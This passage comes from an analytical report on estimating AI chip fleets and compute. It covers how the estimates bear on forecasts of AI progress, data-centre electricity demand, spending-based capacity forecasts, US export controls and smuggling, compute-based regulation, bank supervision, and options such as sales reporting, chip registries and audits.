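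Overall, the group found that progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace in early 2026, and 70% to 90% in its August update. It says most of its uncertainty about timing comes from not knowing what a given amount of compute can achieve. A better chip count wouldn't reduce that uncertainty much.

### Forecasts of developers' compute and AI progress

Forecasts of when the leading developers will run out of other people's compute to take over depend much more on fleet data. In a simple illustration from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's running compute and quadruple it every year while the world's stock triples. Their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches 80% in about five.

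The two companies' starting share depends on how long chips take to install. Epoch's medians for them add up to 2.9 million H100e, which is 18% of the running total if installation takes one quarter and 24% if it takes two. This difference moves the date when their share reaches 80% by about a year.

The growth rate matters more, and Epoch AI's two methods for OpenAI give very different ones:

| Method | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | Growth |
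|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 384,000 H100e | 1.74 million H100e | 4.5-fold |
| Cloud spending | 506,000 H100e | 1.64 million H100e | 3.2-fold |

The methods agree to within 6% for 2025, so the difference comes from their 2024 estimates. With Epoch's figures for Anthropic added (209,000 H100e growing to 1.19 million), combined growth is 4.9-fold under the power method and 4.0-fold under the spending method. If that growth continues and the world's stock keeps tripling each year, the two companies would reach an 80% share in under three years by the power method and in five by the spending method.

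When that happens, the developers can grow no faster than the world's supply unless spending speeds up. Epoch calculates that continued fourfold growth would then require capital spending to more than double every year. The date therefore matters to forecasters of AI progress. The AI Futures Project's 2026 grading put the passage from fully automated coding to superintelligence between late 2027 and mid-2029 if progress kept to 65% of the scenario's pace. Allowing for slower growth in compute and staff moved it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. One of the group's forecasters said in the August update that its compute series dated from December 2025 and that he now expected more AI capital spending. Updating the series would presumably bring the dates forward a little.

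Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, built a forecast in which only growth rates matter. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that an AI model completes half the time. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that it doubled every 7 months from 2019 to 2025. Whitfill and colleagues assume that horizons grow in proportion to the compute a developer spends on research and training:

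future horizon growth = past horizon growth ÷ past compute growth × future compute growth

Growth here means the rate of exponential growth, so if compute growth halves, the horizon takes twice as long to double. The past figures come from OpenAI's tax filings and Epoch's spending data, and the future ones from OpenAI's own projections to 2030. Whitfill and colleagues say they guessed which GPUs OpenAI used, what it paid and how busy the GPUs were. If any of these guesses is off by the same factor throughout, the growth rate is unaffected. The slowdown in compute growth that OpenAI projects moves the forecast date for models handling month-long tasks from 2029 to 2033.

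An error in measured growth doesn't cancel, and it can make the forecast date too early or too late. Suppose the horizon is one hour and the forecast is for when it reaches a month, or 167 working hours. If compute growth falls to half its past rate, the horizon doubles every 14 months, and the 7.4 doublings needed take about 103 months. Now suppose the analyst measured past compute growth as 3.8 times a year when it was 3.3. If the projection of future growth is right, the forecast is about 11 months too late. If the error comes from overestimating how fast chips get cheaper, the projection is too high as well, and the forecast is about 9 months too early.

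More recent data have tested the assumption of proportional growth. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, almost twice as fast as in the period Whitfill and colleagues studied. Epoch expected OpenAI's compute to grow about fourfold in 2026, much as it had in 2025. Errors in the fleet data are far too small to explain why time horizons sped up when compute growth was expected to hold steady.

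Forecasts of AI progress can change when compute grows faster than expected. Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, which estimates when AI could automate most work, originally gave a date of 2040 for human-level AI. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), both compute and algorithms improved faster than the model assumed, and the updated version gives a date in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

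### Electricity demand

Electricity forecasts depend on the number of physical chips and the power each one draws, so errors in H100e often affect them less. For example, Epoch's January 2026 revision of the TPU mix raised the estimate of Google's computing power far more than the estimate of its chip count.

The main US forecast comes from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a government research centre. Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026), in *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, worked it out in four steps:

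1. They took shipments of servers and AI chips from the research firms Omdia, S&P Global and IDC.
2. They added up the machines still in service, assuming that an AI chip lasts five years.
3. They multiplied each type's rated power by the average fraction of it that the machines draw, which depends on how busy they are and how much they use when idle.
4. They added storage, networking and cooling.

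The third step can matter as much as the chip count. One million B200s need about 2.08 gigawatts of IT power. With a 20% allowance for cooling and other overhead, they would use 21.9 terawatt-hours (TWh) in a year at full power. If an idle server draws 20% of its rated power and the draw rises in a straight line with use, the 80% utilisation assumed for training in the Berkeley model would give an average draw of 84%, or about 18 TWh. The 20% utilisation assumed for inference in 2030 would give a draw of 36%, or about 8 TWh.

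The reference forecast for all US data centres in 2030 is 649 TWh, or 11.8% of the country's electricity. Smith and colleagues then changed the inputs:

| Change to the reference case | TWh in 2030 | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| 15% fewer GPUs and custom AI chips | 578 | −11% |
| 15% more custom AI chips | 664 | +2% |
| AI chips last four years | 590 | −9% |
| Inference servers draw 30% when idle and are 30% busy | 782 | +20% |
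| Lowest values together | 521 | −20% |
| Highest values together | 843 | +30% |

The 15% variation in shipments is modest, since Epoch's Blackwell count differed from Nvidia's own by that much and Epoch is less confident about every other designer. Even so, a 30% error in chip numbers would change the forecast by roughly 22% if the effect scales proportionally, about as much as the change in how inference servers behave does.

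Revisions to shipment data change estimates for past years as well as forecasts. The laboratory's 2024 report had forecast 325 to 580 TWh for 2028. ITPro's *Data center power demand to triple in US off AI boom* linked that range to the assumed number of GPUs shipped. The 2026 report forecasts 464 TWh for 2028, near the middle of the range, but it lowered the estimates for earlier years, mainly because the data firms had cut their counts of GPUs shipped in 2023 and 2024. Its figure for 2024 is 192 TWh.

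The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that tracks energy supply and demand, projects global growth from 485 TWh in 2025 to 950 TWh in 2030 in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. This is close to its projection from a year earlier because it expects shortages of chips, grid connections and equipment to hold back growth despite higher spending.

The IEA's model also starts from industry projections of server shipments, and the IEA acknowledges in *Energy demand from AI* that even current consumption is substantially uncertain. The research firm Gartner expects data centres to use 565 TWh in 2026, up 26% from 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *BNEF nearly doubles its US data center power forecast to 194GW* (2026). That implies about 448 TWh in 2025, 8% less than the IEA's figure for a year that is already over, although the two may define data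 centres differently.

Agreement between the Berkeley and IEA forecasts is weak evidence for either. Mytton (2026) notes in *AI data center energy in 2026* that the IEA extended Berkeley's method to the rest of the world, so a shared mistake in shipments or utilisation would affect both.

Utilities often forecast demand from requests to connect new sites, which brings in a different error. A developer looking for one site can apply in several places, and each utility counts the request. In the UK, 140 proposed data centres would need 50 gigawatts, 5 gigawatts more than the country's peak demand, according to the IET's *IEA warns AI data centre electricity use will triple by 2030*. Suppose that every project has applied twice, that half of the real projects go ahead, and that those use 70% of the power they asked for:

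50 gigawatts ÷ 2 × 0.5 × 0.7 ≈ 9 gigawatts

The three factors are illustrative, but each describes a real problem. The IEA notes that many projects won't happen, and that data centre operators often request oversized connections at first and fill them slowly. Forecasts based on chips avoid the duplicates, since a chip can't run in two places at once, but a local utility can't use them to find out where the chips will go.

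Power forecasts for the 2030s have also changed a lot. In 2026, the research firm BloombergNEF nearly doubled its forecast for US data centres, to 194 gigawatts. The US grid has never connected more than 7.1 gigawatts of data centre capacity in a year.

### Capacity from spending guidance

Investors and forecasters often want to know next year's capacity before anyone has sold the chips, so they start from what companies say they will spend. The simplest method multiplies growth in spending by the improvement in computing power per dollar. Epoch AI puts growth in hyperscalers' capex at about 70% a year and the improvement in chips at about 30%:

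1.7 × 1.3 ≈ 2.2

New capacity grew 2.7-fold in 2025, so the simple method's forecast would have been about a fifth too low. One likely reason is that a growing share of the money went to servers. Epoch allows for this by forecasting 2- to 3-fold growth. In 2026, higher memory prices could make the simple method's forecast too high, since they raise spending without adding chips.

Dean applied a more detailed version to individual companies in April 2025. He multiplied each company's announced spending by the share he expected it to spend on AI servers, then divided by a cost of $20,000 to $23,000 per H100e. The table adds his expected purchases to the fleets he gave for the end of 2024 and compares the totals with Epoch's later estimates. His 2024 figure for Amazon covers only that year's purchases, so Amazon's total is a minimum.

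| Company | Announced for 2025 | AI server share | Expected purchases, H100e | Implied fleet, end of 2025 | Epoch's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | $80 billion | 70% | 2.4 million | 3.5 million | just under 3.5 million |
| Google | $75 billion | 58% | 2.2 million | 4.0 million | about 5 million |
| Amazon | $100 billion | 48% | 2.2 million | at least 2.9 million | about 2.5 million |
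| Meta | $65 billion | 54% | 1.6 million | 2.7 million | 2.3 million |
| xAI | $30 billion | 100% | 1.3 million | 1.5 million | 0.55 million |

Dean's forecasts for the first four fleets add up to at least 13.1 million H100e, compared with about 13.3 million in Epoch's estimates. The individual forecasts were less accurate, and some of the close results were lucky. Dean used Microsoft's $80 billion plan for the fiscal year ending in June 2025 as its spending for the calendar year. Amazon spent about $130 billion, 30% more than it had announced, yet Epoch's estimate of its fleet is below Dean's minimum. Either less of the money went to AI servers than he assumed, or each H100e cost more.

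Meta's result suggests that the cost per H100e was part of the problem. Meta spent $72 billion, and 54% of that is about $39 billion. Epoch estimates that Meta's fleet grew by about 1.5 million H100e, which works out to $26,000 each, compared with Dean's $22,000.

The xAI forecast failed because the spending didn't happen on the scale announced. xAI had talked of spending about $30 billion on AI servers in 2025, but its AI capex that year was $12.7 billion. Even allowing for outside investors' money and for chips that Epoch hasn't counted, xAI's announced spending was a poor guide to its capacity. Established companies with large cash flows generally met or exceeded their guidance, while xAI still had to raise much of the money.

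Plans given in gigawatts leave out even more. OpenAI has forecast "low double-digit" gigawatts of capacity in 2027, up from 1.9 at the end of 2025. Capacity would grow 2.3 times a year if it reached ten gigawatts and 2.8 times a year if it reached fifteen. Epoch uses twelve as an example. The forecast doesn't specify which chips OpenAI will install, so the number of H100e is even less certain than the number of gigawatts.

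Anthropic's plans show how long announced spending can take to become hardware. In November 2025 it announced a $50 billion investment in US computing infrastructure. Epoch AI later traced almost the same amount of debt to the TPU racks and the buildings that will hold them. Adding the gigawatts quoted for the investment and for the debt-funded project would count the same capacity twice. Lenders expect to have paid out about $24 billion of the $34.5 billion for the racks, or 70%, by summer 2027. A forecaster who counted all the racks at the announcement would have been more than a year and a half early on the remaining 30%.

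Broadcom and the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone describe the rack deal as the start of a platform for more than 20 gigawatts of AI hardware through 2028. At that deal's price of at most $34.5 billion a gigawatt, 20 gigawatts of racks would cost up to $690 billion. That is about seven times the combined value of the first deal and the $63 billion deal that followed in October 2026.

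## What the uncertainty does to policy decisions

Better data on chip fleets costs money and is worth having only where it could change a decision. That depends on whether the plausible range of estimates includes the value at which the decision would change. Suppose a government would tighten a rule if more than 100,000 chips a year were reaching China. With a range of 200,000 to 1 million, it would tighten the rule wherever the true figure fell, but with a range of 50,000 to 150,000, better data could change its decision.

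The test works only if the estimate measures the quantity that the decision depends on. The estimates used in arguments over selling chips to China often measured something else.

### Huawei's output and the sale of Nvidia chips

In 2025 the US government had to decide whether Nvidia could sell China the H20 and, later, the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing power. Opponents of the sales cited low figures for Huawei's output, and Nvidia cited high ones.

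The low figure was the Commerce Department's 200,000 chips for 2025. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2025) cited it in a July letter, arguing that a ban on H20 sales was unlikely to push Chinese buyers towards domestic chips because Chinese firms couldn't match Nvidia's scale. But Jeffrey Kessler, the official who gave Congress the figure, warned at the same hearing against "a false sense of security" because China was catching up quickly, according to Bloomberg Law.

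Nvidia gave the government a report forecasting that Huawei would sell 1 million AI chips in 2025. The Wire China, a news magazine that reviewed the report, found that Nvidia had done no new modelling and relied on estimates from outside sources, including SemiAnalysis, Bernstein and Morgan Stanley. Nvidia also warned that Huawei had "the flexibility to satisfy global AI chip demand."

Compared with IDC's later count of about 812,000 chips, Nvidia's number was about a quarter too high, and the Commerce Department's was far too low as a guide to sales. Yet Nvidia drew the worse conclusion. According to Epoch AI figures in The Wire China, Huawei accounted for 6% of the AI chips sold worldwide in the first quarter of 2026 and about 3% of their computing power.

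Chris McGuire, who helped design the US chip controls, calculated a middle and a high case for Huawei in *China's AI Chip Deficit* (2025), published by the think tank Council on Foreign Relations. In the middle case, Huawei would make 400,000 of its 910C chips in 2025 and produce less than 3% as much computing power as Nvidia. In the high case, it would make 800,000 and produce about 5%. McGuire mistakenly described 800,000 as double the highest public estimate, but SemiAnalysis had published a figure of 805,000 three months earlier. He gave SemiAnalysis's estimate for 2025 as 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips, which looks like its forecast for 2026. His high case was therefore close to what happened, and his conclusion still held.

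The table applies the test to three claims from the debate, using 2025 output. The low and high columns correspond to 200,000 and about 800,000 chips.

| Claim | Where the answer changes | Low figure | High figure | Does the difference decide it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei is close to matching Nvidia | Half of Nvidia's computing power, about 7.5 million 910Cs | about 1% of Nvidia's | about 5% of Nvidia's | No |
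| Huawei makes enough to replace a year of H20 sales | 150,000 H100e, the rated speed of the 1 million H20s sold in 2024 | 70,000–160,000 H100e | 560,000 H100e | Yes |
| A million H200s would add more than Huawei's yearly output | 1 million H100e | 70,000–160,000 H100e | 560,000 H100e | No |

Only one claim in the table, the committee's July argument about replacing H20s, depends on which figure is right. With 200,000 chips Huawei could barely have replaced them, while with 800,000 it could have done so more than three times over, at least in rated speed. But Chinese companies would probably have bought every chip Huawei made even without a ban. If a shortage of high-bandwidth memory limited Huawei's output, as Epoch AI concludes for 2026, banning the H20 would have given Huawei more customers without letting it make more chips. To judge whether a ban helps Huawei, officials needed to know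 whether it had unsold chips or spare memory, which neither figure shows.

The H200 decision is less clear-cut when the exports are compared with Huawei's 2026 output. A January 2026 rule allowed H200 sales case by case, and Institute for Progress' *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimated that it could permit up to one million chips. McGuire assumed that Huawei would make 1 million chips that year in the middle case and 2 million in the high case, split equally between the 910C and the 950 series. At the speeds implied by Epoch's estimates, that is roughly 0.65 million or 1.3 million H100e. A million H200s would therefore add about 150% to Huawei's output in the middle case and about 80% in the high case. Both are large additions, but the exports exceed Huawei's output only in the middle case. At the 3 million H200s that McGuire considered, they exceed it in both.

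Neither the 200,000 estimate nor the 800,000 estimate shows whether US limits on chipmaking equipment are working. That depends on how many dies Chinese factories made, and TSMC could have made all the dies in Huawei's 2025 shipments. Lennart Heim, a researcher on chip policy, asked in The Wire China why China would go to TSMC if it could produce that many chips itself. Patel and colleagues, however, estimated that SMIC, Huawei's Chinese manufacturer, could make tens of millions of Ascend dies a year if its advanced lines made nothing else. If they are right, limits on memory matter more than limits on equipment, and officials deciding which to tighten need separate counts of Chinese-made dies and of memory stacks.

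In August 2025 the House Select Committee on the CCP suggested a "rolling technical threshold", under which the Commerce Department would base the permitted performance of exported chips on a yearly intelligence assessment of what China could make and in what volume. If officials decided that Huawei was producing the 910C in commercial quantities, the threshold might rise to around 0.78 H100e, five times the speed of an H20. If they decided that Huawei was still making only small numbers, the limit would be based on a slower chip. Nvidia would have had a direct financial interest in a high estimate under this rule.

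President Trump announced in December 2025 that he would allow H200 sales. The House Select Committee on the CCP objected that month, arguing that total computing power would drive progress in AI more than the efficiency of each chip. Legis1, a service that tracks Congress, reported that Kessler confirmed the first shipments at a hearing in July 2026. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reported that shipments of Nvidia's Hopper chips to China had halted by the end of November.

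### Smuggling and checks on where chips are

Estimates of smuggling span a much wider range than estimates of Huawei's output, but that uncertainty doesn't always affect policy. Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, said in late November 2026 that the United States would tighten controls if it confirmed that some of the most advanced chips had reached China. Such a decision depends on proof of a few shipments, not on whether the total is 290,000 or 1.6 million H100e.

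Decisions about how much to spend on enforcement do need a number. At the July hearing Kessler called his enforcement unit overburdened and defended a request for $215 million more for the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls. Suppose that all of this went on chips, that it prevented a tenth of smuggling, and that keeping one H100e out of China is worth about the chip's price, $30,000. The spending would pay for itself if smuggling exceeded

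$215 million ÷ (0.10 × $30,000) ≈ 72,000 H100e a year

The Center for a New American Security's range for 2024, 13,000 to 599,000 H100e, could not settle the question. Epoch AI's interval for 2025, 189,000 to 1.3 million, lies entirely above the turning point. But if the money prevented only 2% of smuggling, the turning point would rise to about 360,000, inside Epoch's interval. The decision therefore depends as much on how well enforcement works as on how many chips are getting through, and there is even less evidence about how well enforcement works.

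The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require advanced chips that companies export to report their location. In one method, a server at a known place sends the chip a message, the chip signs its reply with a secret key stored in the hardware, and the response time limits how far away the chip can be. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply that takes 10 milliseconds in total must come from within 1,000 kilometres. A chip that should be in Singapore but is in Hong Kong, about 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least 26 milliseconds to answer a Singapore server. A slow reply may only mean a slow network, so the method is better at confirming that a chip is where it should be than at proving that it has moved. Representative Michael McCaul was still looking to the next Congress for chip legislation when he spoke to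 ABC in late November 2026.

Location checks do nothing about rented compute, because the chips stay where the exporter said they would be. ChinaTalk's median estimate is that Chinese companies rent about 1 million H100e abroad, more than twice its median for smuggled chips. But the ranges overlap, at 0.6 to 1.8 million for renting and 0.2 to 1.3 million for smuggling. A government with money or political support for only one measure can't tell from these estimates whether location checks or limits on renting would block more compute.

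### Rules that depend on who holds compute

Governments have written or proposed several rules that require some count of compute, and they have dropped most of those that counted whole fleets.

| Rule or proposal | What it counts | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| US executive order on AI, October 2023 | Large computing clusters and training runs | President Trump revoked it in January 2025, before the Commerce Department had finished the reporting rule |
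| US AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | Chips by country, and each company's compute by location | BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and rescinded it in November 2026 |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Computing operations used to train a model | In application since August 2025 |
| EU Energy Efficiency Directive | Energy use and size of data centres | Operators have reported since 2024 |
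| Select committee proposal, June 2025 | One country's share of the world's frontier-training compute | BIS has not adopted a limit of this kind |
| US remote-access rule, November 2026 | Compute serving companies based in China and other restricted countries | In force, with public comments open until 19 January 2027 |

The 2023 order required companies to report any cluster able to perform more than 10²⁰ operations a second, along with its location. It didn't specify the number format, so the threshold was about 50,000 H100 chips at 8-bit speed or about 100,000 at 16-bit speed. Few companies owned a cluster that large then, but many do now, so the same rule would today give the US government a partial list of the biggest sites.

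The AI Diffusion Rule would have limited most countries to importing about 50,000 H100s' worth of chips each between 2025 and 2027, with exceptions for small orders and approved operators. It would also have barred the largest cloud companies from keeping more than 7% of their AI compute in any one of those countries. To enforce the 7% limit, BIS would have needed to know the size of each company's fleet worldwide and in each capped country. A company could have appeared to comply by hiding some of its chips in a capped country or overstating its worldwide total. According to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026), a new rule replaced this system with licences for particular destinations and customers.

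Outside estimates would have been too rough for limits like those the House Select Committee on the CCP proposed in June 2025. The committee wanted no country without a US defence treaty to host more than 10% of the compute used to train frontier models. It was responding to a deal that reportedly let the United Arab Emirates import 500,000 advanced chips a year. It also asked for agreements to be set in units of compute because chips keep getting faster. That part of the proposal is sound, since 500,000 Blackwell chips provide as much compute as about 1.3 million H100s.

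The 10% limit is harder to apply. Epoch's medians for the five leading developers add up to 6.1 million H100e. If they use 40% for training, as the AI 2027 forecast assumed for the leading company, a country hosting 300,000 H100e of training compute has 12% of the training total and breaks the limit. If they use about two-thirds, matching how Anthropic split its spending between research and serving customers in early 2026, the same country has 7% and complies. Nobody publishes the world's training compute, so whether the country complied would have depended on the training share officials assumed.

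European rules avoid the problem by measuring something the regulated company knows. Under the AI Act, the EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers must notify the European Commission and document the compute they used. A fleet of about 4,300 H100s, running at 30% of their 16-bit speed, would reach that mark in three months:

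10²⁵ ÷ (10¹⁵ × 0.3 × 7.8 million seconds) ≈ 4,300 H100s

Every company in this debate owns or rents far more than that, so a twofold error in its estimated fleet doesn't affect whether it could cross the threshold. The Energy Efficiency Directive covers data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of IT power, enough for about 240 B200s. Operators report energy, water and floor space each year, but not their chips, and the public sees mainly aggregated figures. Site-level data would help with one of the most common errors in power-based estimates, because an operator knows whether a figure covers the computing equipment or the whole building.

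The November 2026 rule depends on who uses compute. Under Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a summary by a law firm, suppliers need a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere will provide more than 12 million units of total processing performance to companies with headquarters or parents in China, Macau or other restricted countries. An H100's total is its speed in trillions of operations a second times the 8 bits of the format:

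1,979 × 8 = 15,832, and 12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 chips

The threshold is about 300 Blackwells, or just over four NVL72 racks. The lowest estimate of what Chinese companies rent abroad is 600,000 H100e, nearly 800 times the threshold, so the case for a rule doesn't depend on a better estimate. Enforcing the rule requires good data about each data centre. The limit applies across linked sites that share work, and it covers access through intermediaries, so an operator has to know who is behind each of its customers.

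A BIS rule requires suppliers to keep records of how a data centre checks its customers and to treat a refusal to provide enough information as a warning sign, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The rule also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. American-owned recipients there are exempt but must report monthly, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). BIS will therefore receive a monthly count of some chips that outside analysts can only estimate.

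The early effects were disruptive. Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to four of the five countries, according to CNA's *Nvidia halts chip shipments to Southeast Asia*. Cloud providers had 90 days to get a licence, and one executive said nobody knew how to apply. Some bankers stopped issuing about $500 million of credit for a Singapore company that planned to supply ByteDance. When a seller can't tell whether it is above or below a legal threshold, it may stop selling altogether.

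International proposals require the most complete data. In 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, drafted a treaty that would require monitoring of every cluster larger than 16 H100e, to prevent anyone from building superintelligent AI prematurely. No government has adopted it. Missing 5% of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 would leave a million unmonitored, enough for ten clusters of 100,000. An estimate of the world total accurate to within 5% would be excellent for a forecast, but it would not be enough to enforce this treaty, which would need a record of nearly every chip.

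### What bank supervisors can't see

The Bank of England said on 26 November 2026 that the financing of AI was "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" (Milliken and Seers, *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*, Reuters). It expected hyperscalers to issue more than $305 billion of debt in 2026. It estimated that their debt and off-balance-sheet commitments totalled over $4 trillion, according to Bloomberg's *AI firms' $4 trillion exposure amplifies global market risks* (2026).

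Off-balance-sheet commitments are promises, such as leases, purchase agreements and guarantees, that a company doesn't record as debt. Much of the borrowing goes through special-purpose companies that these promises support. World Journal's *英國央行：AI舉債暴增 金融風險升溫*, a Chinese-language account of the Bank of England's warning, reports that this makes it harder to assess whether the hyperscalers could meet their future liabilities. The $4 trillion includes payments for capacity that the hyperscalers will use over many years, so it is not an estimate of possible losses. Adding the special-purpose companies' own debt to it would count some of the same money twice.

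The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (July 2026) warned that lenders may not know the full extent of their own exposure. A bank might lend to a cloud company, hold bonds of the company that owns its chips, and finance a credit fund that lent to the cloud company's landlord. If all three depend on rent from one AI developer, the bank has one large risk that its records show as three smaller ones.

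The Bank of England relies on outside estimates. In its September record, its Financial Policy Committee put global AI debt issuance at about $450 billion by early that month. The committee cited Morgan Stanley for the comparison with 2025 and JP Morgan for a forecast of $4.1 trillion of debt-financed spending between 2026 and 2030, according to ANI's *Bank of England says AI investment boom raises financial risks*. Both banks earn fees from arranging bond sales. The $450 billion figure covers the whole AI sector, so it isn't comparable with the $305 billion figure, which covers only hyperscalers.

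The gaps in the data seemed not to matter in July for the broad question of whether British banks could survive a fall in AI shares. The Bank modelled a 45% fall in US shares over six quarters and a 2.2-point fall in UK output, and concluded that the economic damage was no worse than in stress tests UK banks had already passed. On the day it warned about AI in November, it also announced plans to cut some lenders' capital requirements. But it had said in July that the stock of AI debt, whose small size had limited the danger until then, was growing fast, so its conclusion needs regular rechecking.

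The gaps matter much more for a loan secured on chips. Suppose a lender finances the full price of a set of chips and the borrower repays an equal amount each year for five years. After two years, 60% of the loan is outstanding. If chips lose value evenly over a life of *T* years, they are then worth 1 − 2/*T* of their price:

- 67% if they last six years, which covers the loan
- 60% if they last five years, which only just covers it
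- 33% if they last three years, which leaves almost half of the loan uncovered

The turning point is a chip life of five years. Nvidia cites four to six years and Michael Burry two to three, so the plausible range lies on both sides. The Bank called the evidence on how quickly chips lose value mixed. Most of the debt so far has paid for buildings, but the Bank cited a JP Morgan estimate that chips may need more than $2 trillion of funding over five years. Supervisors could learn a lot from resale prices and rents by chip model, but lenders and cloud companies don't have to publish either.

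### Options for better data

The cheapest option is to collect the sales data that chip sellers already have. Five companies design nearly all AI chips, apart from those of smaller Chinese firms. If each confidentially reported its sales by model, buyer and country to a regulator every quarter, chip counts would no longer depend on estimates of price and product mix, which cause most of their error. In December 2026 Nvidia's top lawyer, Tim Teter, gave lawmakers detailed accounts of its customers and their ties to the Chinese government. Representative Brian Mast said that Teter "knew all the answers", according to The Standard's *Nvidia's top lawyer contradicts CEO Huang in interview, US lawmakers say* (2026). The sales reports would be less reliable about final owners, because Nvidia itself estimates which companies its server makers supply.

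Confidential reporting has drawbacks for companies and the public. Rivals would learn from leaked reports who is buying what, and an overburdened agency might never analyse the reports. Outsiders couldn't check the official figures. The Commerce Department's 200,000 figure circulated for months without a published definition, which made it easy to misuse. A regulator could reduce both problems by publishing regional totals a few months late and explaining what they count. Bank supervisors could do something similar by collecting each lender's exposure to the developers whose rent ultimately repays the debt.

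Companies could also publish fleet figures in their annual accounts. SpaceX gave chip counts for its data centres in its prospectus and still sold its shares, so this is feasible. Investors would get figures the company is legally responsible for, and analysts could stop inferring fleet sizes from capex. A useful minimum would be year-end H100e and IT power, each split into owned and rented, since reporting both sides of a rental prevents double counting.

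Companies would object that rivals and suppliers could use the numbers. The objection is strong for a breakdown by chip model, which would show Nvidia how much each customer depends on it. It is weaker for a single total published two months late, because a fleet growing 2.6-fold a year would already be about 17% larger. Filings would miss private companies such as ByteDance and Huawei and, unless the rules required it, wouldn't show how Google divides its chips between DeepMind and its other businesses.

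A chip registry would record each chip's serial number, owner and location, and update the record when any of these changed. It is the only option that would support a limit on each country's compute, and it would help investigators trace smuggled chips. If each entry cost $20 over a chip's life, registering 20 million chips would cost $400 million. For a $25,000 chip, the $20 would be less than 0.1% of the price. The registry could start at the factory, where a US rule, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), already requires due diligence by the companies that manufacture and package advanced chips. Malaysia is moving towards a national version. Its trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote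 Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

Smugglers have already found ways around serial numbers. Asia Financial's *Nvidia Looking Into How Its Chips Ended Up In China*, citing The Information, reports that in 2024 some buyers copied the serial numbers of their Supermicro servers onto other machines, and some changed the numbers in the servers' software. Five people involved in smuggling said they had evaded Supermicro's inspections. A secret key inside the chip would be much harder to copy than a label, but it would be hard to add to chips already in use without one. The registry's database would also be a security risk, because anyone who stole it would have the locations of the most valuable computing sites in the world.

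Independent auditors could check declared fleets without counting every chip. If 5% of the chips at a site are missing, a random sample of 60 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them:

1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95

To find a 1% shortfall with the same confidence, auditors need to sample about 300 chips. The size of the site hardly affects this number, so auditing the largest data centres would cost little relative to what the sites are worth. The auditors, not the operator, must choose the sample, and they must test the chips themselves, because a copied label would pass a visual check. Operators may resist letting outsiders into their buildings, and an auditor paid by the operator has a reason to be lenient. To find out who is using the chips, auditors would also need customer contracts and usage records, which are more sensitive than a count of the hardware.
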